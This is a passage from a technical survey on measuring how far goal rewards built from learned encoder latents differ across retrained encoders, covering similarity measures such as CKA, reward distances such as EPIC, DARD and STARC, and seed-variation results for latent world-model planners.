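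ReSi includes tests that make no such assumption. In one, Klabunde, Wald and their team trained ten models per dataset with different seeds and checked whether pairs with less similar latents also had less similar outputs. ReSi has six tests in all, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. No measure did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while the Jaccard version of neighbour overlap did best for vision.

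Even the better correlations were modest. For a ResNet18 image classifier on a 100-class dataset, the rank correlation between latent similarity and similarity of predictions was 0.36 for Jaccard overlap, 0.30 for CKA, 0.24 for Procrustes distance, 0.13 for PWCCA and 0.12 for RSA. When the target was the difference in accuracy, the correlation was 0.36 for CKA but −0.11 for Jaccard overlap. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) reports higher correlations on the same benchmark for variants of CKA that follow random walks among the images or combine several layers. A goal reward uses only one layer, so the variant that combines layers would include differences that the agent never encounters.

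These results come from classifiers, and none of the tests involves distance to a goal. Still, they suggest that a general similarity score is a weak substitute for checking the quantity of interest. For a goal reward, that quantity is the distance to the goal, which is easy to compute from the latents.

### Chance agreement and sampling error

A raw score can also be high for two unrelated encoders. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of latent size d to the number of images n. Procrustes distance and RSA have a similar bias. For independent Gaussian latents with equal variance in every direction, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). Two unrelated encoders with 192-dimensional latents would therefore score about 0.49 on 200 images and 0.02 on 10,000. REEF, a method for tracing where a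 language model came from, computes CKA on 200 samples, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026).

The bias arises because the usual formula includes each image's comparison with itself. Debiased CKA leaves these terms out, which removes most of the inflation. But Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They propose an alternative that uses the same quantities as CKA but subtracts where CKA divides, and the square of this measure does have an unbiased estimator. They don't claim that it is a better measure in general.

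Gröger and colleagues offer a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each image's latent from one encoder meets another image's latent from the other, and recompute the score. After 200 shuffles, they take the value τ that about 95% of the scores stay below. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

for a measure whose maximum is 1. Neighbour overlap needs this correction less, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) whatever the latent size, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 images.

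Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks converge on a common representation as they grow. Before calibration, CKA between the vision and language models rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, that correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. These models differ far more than two retrained encoders do, and their test items are varied pictures and captions, not near misses of one robot task. Still, the result shows that models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances, so a study of goal rewards should measure both.

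More images reduce chance agreement but cannot correct a poor choice of images. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA converges to a different limit when the sample is biased, however large the sample is. If the images come from random movements of a robot arm, for instance, the arm might rarely touch the cube. A comparison on those images would then give the cube almost no weight, even if both encoders represent it well. Debiasing and calibration don't help here, because the encoders' agreement about the arm is real.

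### What to report for a goal reward

The most direct measure is the Spearman rank correlation between the two encoders' distances from a set of test states to the same goal image. It requires no alignment, works when the latents have different sizes, and is unaffected by uniform scaling. Repeating it for many goals helps detect distortions like the spiral, which may not show up with a single goal image. The spread across goals is worth reporting along with the average, because the average can be high even when the rankings for a few goals have changed completely.

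*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) defines a Triplet Similarity Index, which evaluates whether relative distances from an anchor are consistent across two latent spaces. With the goal image as the anchor, a natural and closely related statistic is p, the share of state pairs that both encoders rank in the same order by distance to the goal image. Without ties, Kendall's rank correlation is τ = 2p − 1. If p = 0.9, switching from one encoder to the other reverses the order of one pair in ten.

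The arm-and-cube example shows that a correlation over all states is not enough. The second quantity to report is neighbour overlap near the goal, meaning how many of the k states closest to the goal under one encoder are also among the k closest under the other. The test set needs many near misses, including states that differ from the goal in only one respect. In a simulator, the objects' true positions can be used to identify these states. Selecting them by one encoder's latent distance would bias the test set towards states that encoder places near the goal. The rank correlation among the near misses is also informative. In the example, it would be 0, compared with nearly 1 over all states.

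CKA or Procrustes distance can still summarize the whole latent space if it is reported with the number of images, the latent size and the chance level. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds that different measures often conflict, and combines several into one. For a goal reward, a combined score would hide whether the encoders differ on states far from the goal or on near misses, and only differences on near misses change what counts as finishing the task. Rank agreement is also limited, because some reorderings would never change what an agent does. For this reason, reward-comparison metrics such as EPIC and STARC compare the rewards themselves.

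## Measuring how far two rewards differ

A reinforcement learning agent maximises its return, the sum of rewards along its whole path, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two rewards with very different values can therefore lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the values greatly but doesn't change the agent's choices. Conversely, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, a reward and its negative have nearly equal values if both are scaled down far enough, but they still rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders.

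Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. These additions cancel along an endless path, except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't influence. A useful distance between rewards should be unaffected by scaling and shaping but still reflect a reversed preference.

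### EPIC step by step

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced such a distance, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It doesn't require training an agent. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which is a collection of transitions (s, a, s′) on which to compare the rewards. Here a is the action that leads from s to s′.
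2. Convert each reward R to its canonical form, C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The average E runs over a random action A and two states S and S′ drawn independently.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the chosen transitions.
4. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The second step removes shaping. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so subtracting that average adds Φ(s) back. The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the part of the shaping that depends on Φ(s′). The last term removes any constant, and taking the correlation then removes differences in scale.

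A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Because of the square root, the distance rises quickly as the correlation drops below 1, so even a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07.

EPIC can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards that have the same best route across a small grid when every move succeeds. One of the rewards has a heavy penalty beside that route, so the best routes differ once the agent can slip, and the EPIC distance between the rewards is therefore 0.27.

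A small EPIC distance limits regret, the return that an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, then in a finite environment the regret under R_A of using π_B is at most

16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ).

K measures how well the chosen transitions cover what the two policies do. If either policy makes some transition 50 times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, K must be at least 50. Whatever D is, the returns of any two policies with the same K can differ by at most 2K‖R_A‖₂/(1 − γ), so the EPIC bound adds information only when D is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above about 0.97.

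### What DARD, STARC and SRRD change

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so computing it requires the reward for impossible moves, such as a robot jumping across a room. A learned reward can return almost any value for such a move. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from a model of the environment.

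Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on a simulated two-jointed arm, using one reward learned from preferences and another learned by regression. Agents trained on the preference reward earned 33 points, while those trained on the regression reward earned 82. EPIC still placed the preference reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked them correctly, with a distance of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward. Wulfe and colleagues don't prove a regret bound.

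STARC is a family of metrics that also use the environment's dynamics. One version picks a fixed policy π, such as random actions, and computes V(s), the expected return from state s under π. It then replaces the reward by

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the random outcome of action a. This is how much better a is than π's usual behaviour in s. The metric divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

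A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. EPIC has no such guarantee, because ‖R_A‖₂ can be large even when this gap is tiny. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.856 for a STARC metric, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

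The drawback is that estimates of the distance can be far from its true value. In a continuous arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was 0, compared with 1.71 for opposite rewards. The estimates still ranked the rewards as expected, but the numbers would be misleading without such reference points.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) introduces the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for datasets that contain rewards for only some of the possible transitions. The missing transitions make EPIC's averages inaccurate. In the paper's eight-state example, a canonical reward that should have been constant had a standard deviation of 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing. SRRD adds four terms to the canonical form so that shaping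 cancels over the transitions in the data.

| Metric | Change from EPIC | Regret guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | none | upper bound for the two optimal policies |
| DARD | takes next states from a model | none |
| STARC | counts only differences that affect the ranking of policies under the given dynamics | upper and lower bounds in finite environments |
| SRRD | adds terms for missing transitions | upper bound |

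### Applying the metrics to latent distance

A latent-distance reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, so R(s, a, s′) = f(s′) = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖. The averages in EPIC's canonical form are then constants, and the formula reduces to f(s′) minus its mean. EPIC becomes the Pearson correlation between the two encoders' rewards, converted to a distance. Each encoder also takes one real image at a time, so it never has to process an impossible move. The problems that motivated DARD and SRRD therefore don't arise if both encoders are available.

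Invariance to shaping makes very little difference here, because shaping one state-only reward into another would add the term −Φ(s), which makes the reward depend on the previous state unless Φ is constant. Any distortion of the latent space that does more than rescale or shift the rewards therefore counts as a difference. The invariance is useful when one system rewards progress, f(s′) − f(s), and another uses f(s′) as its reward. For γ below 1, EPIC correctly gives these a distance of zero, since the canonical form of the progress reward is 1 − γ times that of the other.

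EPIC also ignores constant shifts, which is safe if episodes don't end early. If an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, adding a constant large enough to make every reward positive can teach the agent to delay reaching it.

To compare several retrained encoders:

1. Collect one set of transitions and use it for every encoder.
2. Fix a goal image and encode it separately with each encoder.
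3. Compute each encoder's reward on every transition, using that encoder's own goal latent.
4. Canonicalize the rewards, which for this reward means subtracting the mean.
5. Compute the correlation and EPIC distance for every pair of encoders.
6. Repeat for many goals.

Ten encoders give 45 pairs for each goal. Each encoder appears in nine of those pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and a confidence interval should come from resampling encoders rather than pairs. The correlations are also worth keeping, because one minus their mean is the run-specific share, the part of a standardized reward's variance that differs between retrained encoders.

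Encoders can produce similar rewards that are all wrong. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right when the rewards come from different methods or data. Encoders that differ only in training seed share the same data and objective, so they can all fail to represent the same object.

For latent distance, DARD is a more local measure. Its canonical form becomes f(s′) minus the average of f over the states the agent could have reached from s, so it measures whether the encoders agree on which next steps are better than average. This matters to an agent choosing an action, but the differences can be tiny when each step is short. Wulfe and colleagues warn against using DARD for smooth rewards and give negative distance to a goal as an example. In their maze task, the DARD distance between a well-fitted reward and the true one was 0.195, while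 the EPIC distance was 0.015. When they made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

STARC can discard differences that the agent cannot act on. The two encoders described earlier both record the position of a robot arm, but one also records a cube and the other the lighting. If no action affects the lighting and the reward is minus the squared latent distance, lighting adds the same amount to every policy's return. STARC ignores this term but still counts the difference caused by the missing cube, while EPIC counts both. Discarding such differences requires estimating V separately for each encoder and goal, which Nyanhongo and colleagues say can take as much computation as training a policy.

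### How the choice of states changes the result

In the arm-and-cube example, the correlation of 0.998 over all states gives an EPIC distance of 0.03. Among states where the arm is already at its target, the distance is 0.71. The distance grows as the arm's position varies less across the test states, as the table shows.

| Standard deviation of the arm's position | Correlation of rewards | EPIC distance |
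|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Random exploration produces states like those in the top row. As the agent learns to place the arm, it reaches states like those in the lower rows, and the two rewards diverge just when success begins to depend on the cube. A single EPIC distance is therefore incomplete without a description of the states used to compute it. Reporting the distance separately for random states, states from trained agents and near misses would show this change.

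EPIC distances are sometimes more stable than this. In a simulated maze, Gleave and colleagues compared four learned rewards with the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. Each distance changed by less than a factor of two, and the ranking of the rewards stayed the same. But the difference between a learned reward and the true one may be spread over many states, whereas the missing cube matters mainly near the goal.

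Sparse rewards need even more care. If no sampled state falls within ε of the goal under one encoder, that encoder's reward is constant across the sample and its correlation with any other reward is undefined. Wulfe and colleagues had this problem with small samples of a goal-based reward, so they switched to transitions from an expert, which reached the goal more often.

### Rank correlation for planners

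EPIC depends on the sizes of rewards as well as their order. Spearman and Kendall correlation depend only on the order, so they stay the same when distances are squared or otherwise changed without being reordered.

This suits a planner like LeWorldModel's, which keeps the same 30 action sequences whenever two encoders rank all the candidates identically.

An agent that maximizes summed reward can behave differently under two encoders even when both rank states the same way by distance to the goal. Suppose the agent can either stay in a middle state at distance 2 or alternate between a near state at distance 1 and a far state. If the first encoder puts the far state at distance 2.5, alternating gives a total distance of 3.5 every two steps, compared with 4 for staying, so alternating is better. If the second encoder puts the far state at distance 4, alternating gives a total of 5, so staying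 is better. Spearman or Kendall correlation is therefore more relevant for a planner that uses only the final distance, while EPIC is closer to what matters for an agent trained on the dense reward.

### Regret between encoders

The most direct test is to train a policy π_i on encoder i's reward and score it with encoder j's. During the test, π_i still receives latents from its own encoder. The experimenter records the images along its path and computes encoder j's rewards from them. With J_j for the average return under encoder j, the normalized cross-encoder regret is

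[J_j(π_j) − J_j(π_i)] / [J_j(π_j) − J_j(random policy)].

A value of 0 means π_i does as well under encoder j's reward as the policy trained on that reward, and 1 means it does no better than random actions. Negative values are possible because training doesn't always find the best policy. Training several policies per encoder helps distinguish differences between the rewards from chance variation in policy training.

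Training policies to compare rewards takes longer than computing a reward metric. For 25 comparisons in a one-dimensional task, Gleave and colleagues needed 17 seconds for a quick version of EPIC and estimated more than four hours to train the policies. They also show how policy tests can miss a difference. If a user prefers A to B to C and the learned reward ranks A above C above B, the agent goes to A under either ranking. The difference appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B. The same situation arises when a goal image shows an arrangement that the robot can't quite reproduce, because the agent has to settle for a similar one.

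Regret can also be low when an agent fails to move the cube. Suppose the second agent learns to place the arm perfectly but leaves the cube where it was. Its average squared distance under the first encoder is 0.04, compared with 1.04 for random states and 0 for an agent that places both, so its normalized regret is 4%. With a success threshold of 0.1, however, the second agent succeeds in 38% of episodes and the first in all of them. Cross-encoder tests should therefore report success as well as return, and use the objects' true positions if a simulator provides them.

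### States that only an optimizer finds

EPIC averages over the chosen transitions, but an optimizer searches for the states with the highest reward. Those states may be so rare in the test set that errors in their rewards barely affect the average.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show that EPIC distance depends on the transitions used to compute it. Mirage matches the true reward in the maze task except near one distant state, a false goal where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. On transitions from random actions, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, about half that of a reward learned by regression. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.5 for the regression reward. On transitions from the expert, Mirage's distance was even smaller, at 0.00005. It rose to 0.397 on transitions from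 a mixture of expert and random actions, which included the region near the false goal.

The regret bound still holds in such a case, but K becomes very large because the trained policy keeps returning to a state that the test transitions almost never include.

A latent-distance reward has a maximum of zero, which it reaches at the goal image, but another state can also reach it. Suppose two encoders give identical distances to the goal, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, except on one state in 10,000, where the first gives 5 and the second gives 0. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.025. A random sample of 10,000 states has a 37% chance of including none of these exceptions, and the estimated EPIC distance would then be exactly 0. An agent trained on the second encoder's reward may still find one of the exceptional states easier to reach than the goal and stop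 there.

One remedy is to train a policy on each encoder's reward, add the states it visits to the test set and repeat the comparison. This catches the false goals those policies found, though a stronger optimizer might find others. Planning adds another problem because the search ranks action sequences by their predicted latents, and a predicted latent can be close to the goal even if no real image has that latent. Comparing two encoders on recorded images cannot detect this error, so a planner also needs a test that carries out the chosen actions and encodes the resulting images.

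## What changes when only the random seed changes

Syrota and colleagues tested how latent distances change with the training seed. They trained 30 models on each of two image datasets, starting every model from different initial weights. For each dataset, they picked 100 random pairs of test images and measured the distance between each pair's latents in every model. The pairs stayed the same, so any change in a pair's distance came from retraining.

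They compared Euclidean distance, which goal rewards use, with geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between two latents as measured in image space. For each pair they computed the coefficient of variation,

CV = σ/μ,

where μ is the pair's average distance over the 30 models and σ is the standard deviation. A pair whose distance averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 has a CV of 0.2.

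The first dataset was a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, limited to three of the ten digits. Its models had two-dimensional latents and an injective decoder, so they met all the assumptions of the team's theory. The second was CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Its models were ordinary variational autoencoders with 64-dimensional latents and decoders that may not be injective. The geodesic distances varied less on both datasets, with t-statistics for the difference of −8.64 on MNIST and −22.33 on CelebA.

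The paper uses an unusual null hypothesis (the claim a significance test tries to reject), namely that geodesic distances vary less than Euclidean ones. It reports a p-value of 1.00 for both datasets, which means only that the data give no reason to reject that claim. The usual test would start from the opposite claim, and t-statistics this large would reject it with a p-value near zero. The conclusion therefore holds, but the t-statistics overstate how certain it is because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models, so one model with unusually spread-out latents affects every pair.

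### Changes of scale and changes of order

The coefficient of variation (CV) doesn't distinguish a change in overall scale from a change in the goal ranking. Suppose each new seed multiplies all of an encoder's distances by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Every pair then has a CV of 0.2, but no goal ranking changes. The unit of geodesic distance comes from the images and is the same for every model, so some of its greater stability could come only from a more stable scale.

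States can also change order between encoders even when the coefficient is low. If two near misses lie at average distances of 1.00 and 1.05 from the goal, and each distance varies independently by 5% between encoders, the state that is farther on average will be nearer in about a quarter of the encoders.

The CV also depends on the number of latent dimensions. Distances between random points in a space of 64 independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance have a standard deviation of about 9% of their mean, so even if retraining shuffled those distances completely, the CV would be only about 0.09. In two dimensions, the same shuffling would give about 0.52. The CelebA latents may not follow this distribution, but a CV of 0.09 could correspond to very different amounts of change in the two datasets.

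Dividing each model's distances by their average would remove the effect of scale. Testing how states rank by distance to a goal would require a different set of pairs, because a ranking compares many states with one goal, and 100 random pairs rarely share an image. The experiment is good evidence that Euclidean latent distances depend on the seed, but it does not measure how often a new seed changes which of two states is nearer to a goal.

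In the same paper, Syrota and colleagues trained two models from scratch on measurements of gene activity in cells. Both models found similar clusters of cells, but the distances between clusters differed considerably. If goal encoders behaved this way, states in the goal's own cluster would stay near it after retraining, but the order of states in other clusters, ranked by distance from the goal, could change. The team chose this one pair of models as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

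### Why initial weights can affect the final distances

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows when training erases the effect of the initial weights and when it doesn't, for a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear units. It maps an input x to a latent h = W₁x and then to a prediction ŷ = W₂h, and it learns by gradient descent on the squared error.

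The error depends only on the product W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the latents but not the predictions. Contrastive encoders allow the same change of latents.

Saxe and colleagues find that the size of the initial weights decides how much of this freedom training uses. If two networks start from small random weights, Q ends up close to a rotation. Individual units respond differently in the two networks, but the similarity matrices, which list the inner product hᵢ·hⱼ for every pair of inputs, are nearly identical. These inner products determine all distances, since

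‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² = hᵢ·hᵢ + hⱼ·hⱼ − 2hᵢ·hⱼ,

so the two networks also agree on every goal ranking. Networks that start from large random weights learn the same map from inputs to predictions, but their similarity matrices differ.

This happens because the learning equations imply that, when the learning rate is small, the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant during training. If both sets of weights start near zero, the matrix stays near zero, so the two layers finish in balance. Large initial weights are usually out of balance, and training preserves the imbalance.

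This can affect a goal, as the earlier example of states a and b shows. Let the inputs be the displacements of the puck and the hand, with the goal at the origin, a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 3). Suppose the network must reproduce both displacements and passes each through its own pair of weights, w₁ and then w₂. Training brings the product w₁w₂ to 1 but leaves w₁² − w₂² unchanged.

| Initial weights for the puck | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Distance of a | Distance of b | Nearer to the goal |
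|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both tiny and positive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | a |
| w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.1 | 3 | b |

The hand's weights start tiny and positive in both rows. The two networks are trained on the same data and make the same perfect predictions, but they rank a and b in opposite orders because one weight started at a different value.

More generally, Saxe and colleagues prove that two networks trained in the same environment have identical similarity matrices if both solve the task with the smallest possible weights. In the table, the squares of all four weights add up to 4 for the first network and about 6.5 for the second.

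Real goal encoders differ from this model in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. They have many nonlinear layers, and their optimizers usually give each weight its own step size, so the imbalance is no longer guaranteed to stay constant. LeWorldModel's released configuration uses such an optimizer, AdamW, with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so favours the balanced solution. SIGReg also penalises unequal variances directly. The theory gives a reason why seeds can matter, but it doesn't predict how much a particular encoder's goal rankings will vary. An easy way to test it is to retrain an encoder from smaller initial weights and see whether its rankings vary less.

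### Training seeds in latent planners

The available seed tests for planners measure task success rather than latent distance. Maes and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel and two comparison systems, PLDM and DINO-WM, with three training seeds each and tested every model on the same 50 Push-T trajectories. LeWorldModel and PLDM both learn their encoder and predictor together from pixels. DINO-WM keeps its pretrained encoder frozen, so its results show only the effect of retraining the predictor.

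| Model | Success over three training seeds (%) | Encoder | Spread from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96.0 ± 2.83 | reinitialized | 2.8 |
| PLDM | 78.0 ± 5.0 | reinitialized | 5.9 |
| DINO-WM | 92.0 ± 1.63 | frozen | 3.8 |

For comparison, the last column gives the calculated standard deviation that 50 independent attempts would produce if every attempt had the same chance of success. Reusing the same trajectories should make the actual variation due to chance somewhat smaller.

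Each trajectory counts for 2 percentage points, so only two sets of scores fit LeWorldModel's mean and standard deviation: 92, 98 and 98, or 94, 94 and 100. In both, the best and worst training runs are three trajectories apart. Maes and colleagues conclude that training is stable and reproducible, which is fair if the claim is limited to success on this task. They also note that PLDM varies more than the other two. Its lower success rate alone could explain this, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time has more room to vary than one that succeeds 96%.

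The table is harder to interpret because results also vary with the planner's random seed. When Cheung and He repeated runs changing only that seed, the success rate on Push-T had a standard deviation of 6.0 points, twice what Maes and colleagues found across training seeds. The success rate varied less on TwoRoom, where an agent has to get from one room to another through a door, ranging from 82 to 88%.

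Cheung and He also used three training seeds, but they started each run from the released checkpoint for the task and continued training for five epochs at a low learning rate. Because all three runs for a task began with the same trained encoder, the fine-tuned encoders may have stayed close to it. On Push-T, success changed by +2.00, 0.00 and −1.33 points between the first and fifth epochs. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation on 50 trajectories can't resolve differences below roughly 4 to 7 points, so the difference in sign means little. These runs show how much extra training changes one encoder, but training from scratch could change it much more.

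### An effect that disappeared on another checkpoint

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, gives a reason to be cautious about findings from a single encoder. Critics of latent planning have argued that two states can be close in latent space even when a wall separates them. If so, a planner should fail more often when the goal is in the other room. The reproduction tested this prediction on 110 matched pairs of episodes. In each pair, one goal was in the agent's room and the other was beyond the wall at almost the same straight-line distance.

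| Model and test | Same room | Other room | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 79.1% | 40.0% | +39.1 |
| Early checkpoint, action scale corrected | 74.5% | 61.8% | +12.7 |
| Later checkpoint | 14.5% | 20.9% | −6.4 |

The first result looked very strong. The design and the list of episodes were on record before the test, and a program that knew the true positions could reach every goal in either room. But correcting the scale of the actions given to the same model removed about two-thirds of the advantage. On the later checkpoint the advantage changed sign, but the 95% interval runs from −16.4 to +3.7 points, so the test doesn't establish a reversal. It does rule out the 20-point advantage that the study was designed to detect. The later model also reached far fewer of these goals overall, which could hide a real difference.

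Every training run used seed 0, but the two checkpoints differed in how the program prepared images and actions, in learning rate, in the weight of SIGReg and in the number of past frames that the predictor received. The result shows that a large effect measured on one trained model may not carry over to another. We can't tell from it whether changing the seed alone would have removed this effect.

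Another comparison in the reproduction is closer to simple retraining. The later checkpoint used nearly the same recipe as the released one, apart from its seed, its numerical precision and possibly the length of training. On 50 short-range goals, the later checkpoint succeeded 47 times and the released one 42 times. The later checkpoint's three failures were all among the released checkpoint's eight. If failures were random, such a complete overlap would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The shared failures were on some of the longest routes, so those episodes were probably hard for both models. The overlap suggests that separately trained planners can agree about easy goals, though it comes from one pair of models.

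The next table sorts the tests by what happened to the encoder. Only tests that retrain the encoder from new random weights, using the same recipe, show the effect of the training seed.

| Test | Encoder | What varied | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrota and colleagues | reinitialized | training seed | latent distances |
| Maes and colleagues, LeWorldModel and PLDM | reinitialized | training seed | success |
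| Maes and colleagues, DINO-WM | left alone | predictor's training seed | success |
| Cheung and He, training seeds | fine-tuned from a released checkpoint | seed for further training | success and prediction error |
| Cheung and He, planning seeds | left alone | planner's random draws | success |
| *Action-Consequence Alignment* | left alone | planner's random draws | success |
| TwoRoom reproduction, early and later checkpoints | reinitialized | training recipe | success by room |

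Scores from different teams can't make up for the small number of seed tests. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) and *Action-Consequence Alignment* report LeWorldModel success rates of 87% and 94%, respectively, on TwoRoom, 86% and 67% on Reacher (a task with a two-jointed arm), 96% and 81% on Push-T, and 74% and 59% on OGBench-Cube. Three of the four gaps are at least 15 points, far more than the spread over training seeds on Push-T. But the second team trained on two-frame snippets under another group's protocol, so the gaps reflect differences in recipe and test as well as seed.

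### What success rates miss

Two encoders can have the same success rate and still rank states differently. In the tests by Maes and colleagues, each goal image comes from later in the same recorded trajectory as the starting state, so the agent can always reach it. Every encoder places the goal image at distance zero from itself. A planner that reaches the goal never has to choose between a and b, so a disagreement about which near miss is better doesn't affect the success rate.

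Two models with high success rates can disagree on only a few trajectories. If each succeeds on 48 of 50, their outcomes can differ on at most four. At 80% success, both could fail on the same ten trajectories, or each could fail on a different ten, and their averages would be the same. Results for individual episodes are therefore more informative than averages. Cheung and He report that after five epochs of further training on Push-T, successes rose from 405 to 426 out of 450 attempts. The net gain of 21 came from 31 failures that became successes and 10 successes that became failures.

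Two models can also score similarly on short-range goals but very differently on others. In the TwoRoom reproduction, the early checkpoint reached 78% of goals taken from 25 frames ahead, and the released checkpoint reached 84%. With goals 100 frames ahead and the same budget of 50 steps, the early checkpoint reached 54% and the released one only 12%. The cause could be the encoder, the predictor or the number of past frames, so this isn't evidence of different goal rankings.

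A success rate depends on the encoder, the predictor and the search together, so outcomes can also change when the encoder's weights don't. In the reproduction, recalculating the stored averages in one model's normalization layers, without changing any weights, moved its prediction loss on held-out data by less than 2% but changed the outcome of 7 of 50 planning episodes. The search method matters even more. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time with the cross-entropy method, 84% with the gradient-based optimizer Adam and 26% with plain gradient descent.

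Tests that read physical quantities from the latents also don't establish whether two encoders give similar distances. In the reproduction, a linear formula could recover the agent's position almost equally well from two encoders trained with different recipes, with R² values of 0.9977 and 0.9971. Yet the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the latents spread across, was 18.6 for one and 67.8 for the other, out of a possible 192. A linear formula can undo any stretch of the latent space, but the stretch still affects Euclidean distance to a goal.

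Measuring the distances themselves avoids these problems. In the reproduction's one measured encoder, two positions in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as two positions in the same room at equal physical distance. This ratio bears directly on the goal ranking because it shows how much a wall between two positions increases their latent distance. It comes from a single early checkpoint, and a new seed might give a different ratio. Each of the reproduction's training runs cost about $6, so training ten encoders that differ only in their seed to test this would cost about $60. Comparing their distances to a set of goal images requires no planning.

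## Latent dimension, architecture and pretraining

Besides reseeding an encoder, designers change the dimension of its latent, its architecture, the weights of its loss terms, and whether it starts from a pretrained network. These choices can stretch latent distances, and they can also leave a feature of the scene out of the latent, in which case designers can't use a goal image to specify that feature.

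In the earlier example, the goal has the puck and the hand both at zero, state a has the puck off by 2, and state b has the hand off by 3. Suppose the latent can hold only one number.

| What the single number records | Distance of a | Distance of b | Nearer to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck displacement | 2 | 0 | b |
| Hand displacement | 0 | 3 | a |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 3 | a |

An encoder that records only the puck's position gives state b the maximum reward, however far the hand has moved. One that records the sum of the puck and hand positions can still give the maximum reward to a wrong state, such as the puck at 2 and the hand at −2, because the two errors cancel. A smaller success threshold doesn't exclude these states, because their latent distance from the goal is zero.

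Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when a scene can vary in more independent ways than the latent has dimensions. A theorem of topology, invariance of domain, implies that no continuous function maps a region of N-dimensional states one-to-one into fewer than N numbers. Neural encoders are continuous, so some goals must share their latent with other states. Which features are lost depends on the training objective and the data.

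### A walking robot with two and three latent dimensions

*Constrained Skill Discovery* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The encoder takes 37 measurements instead of images and compresses them to two numbers. The measurements are the position, orientation and velocities of the robot's body, and the angles and velocities of its joints.

The robot trains without a task. For each episode the program draws a random vector z, called a skill, and rewards the robot for moving through the latent space in the direction and by the amount that z specifies. With N steps in an episode, the reward at each step is

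r = 1 / (1 + σ‖N(φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) − z‖²),

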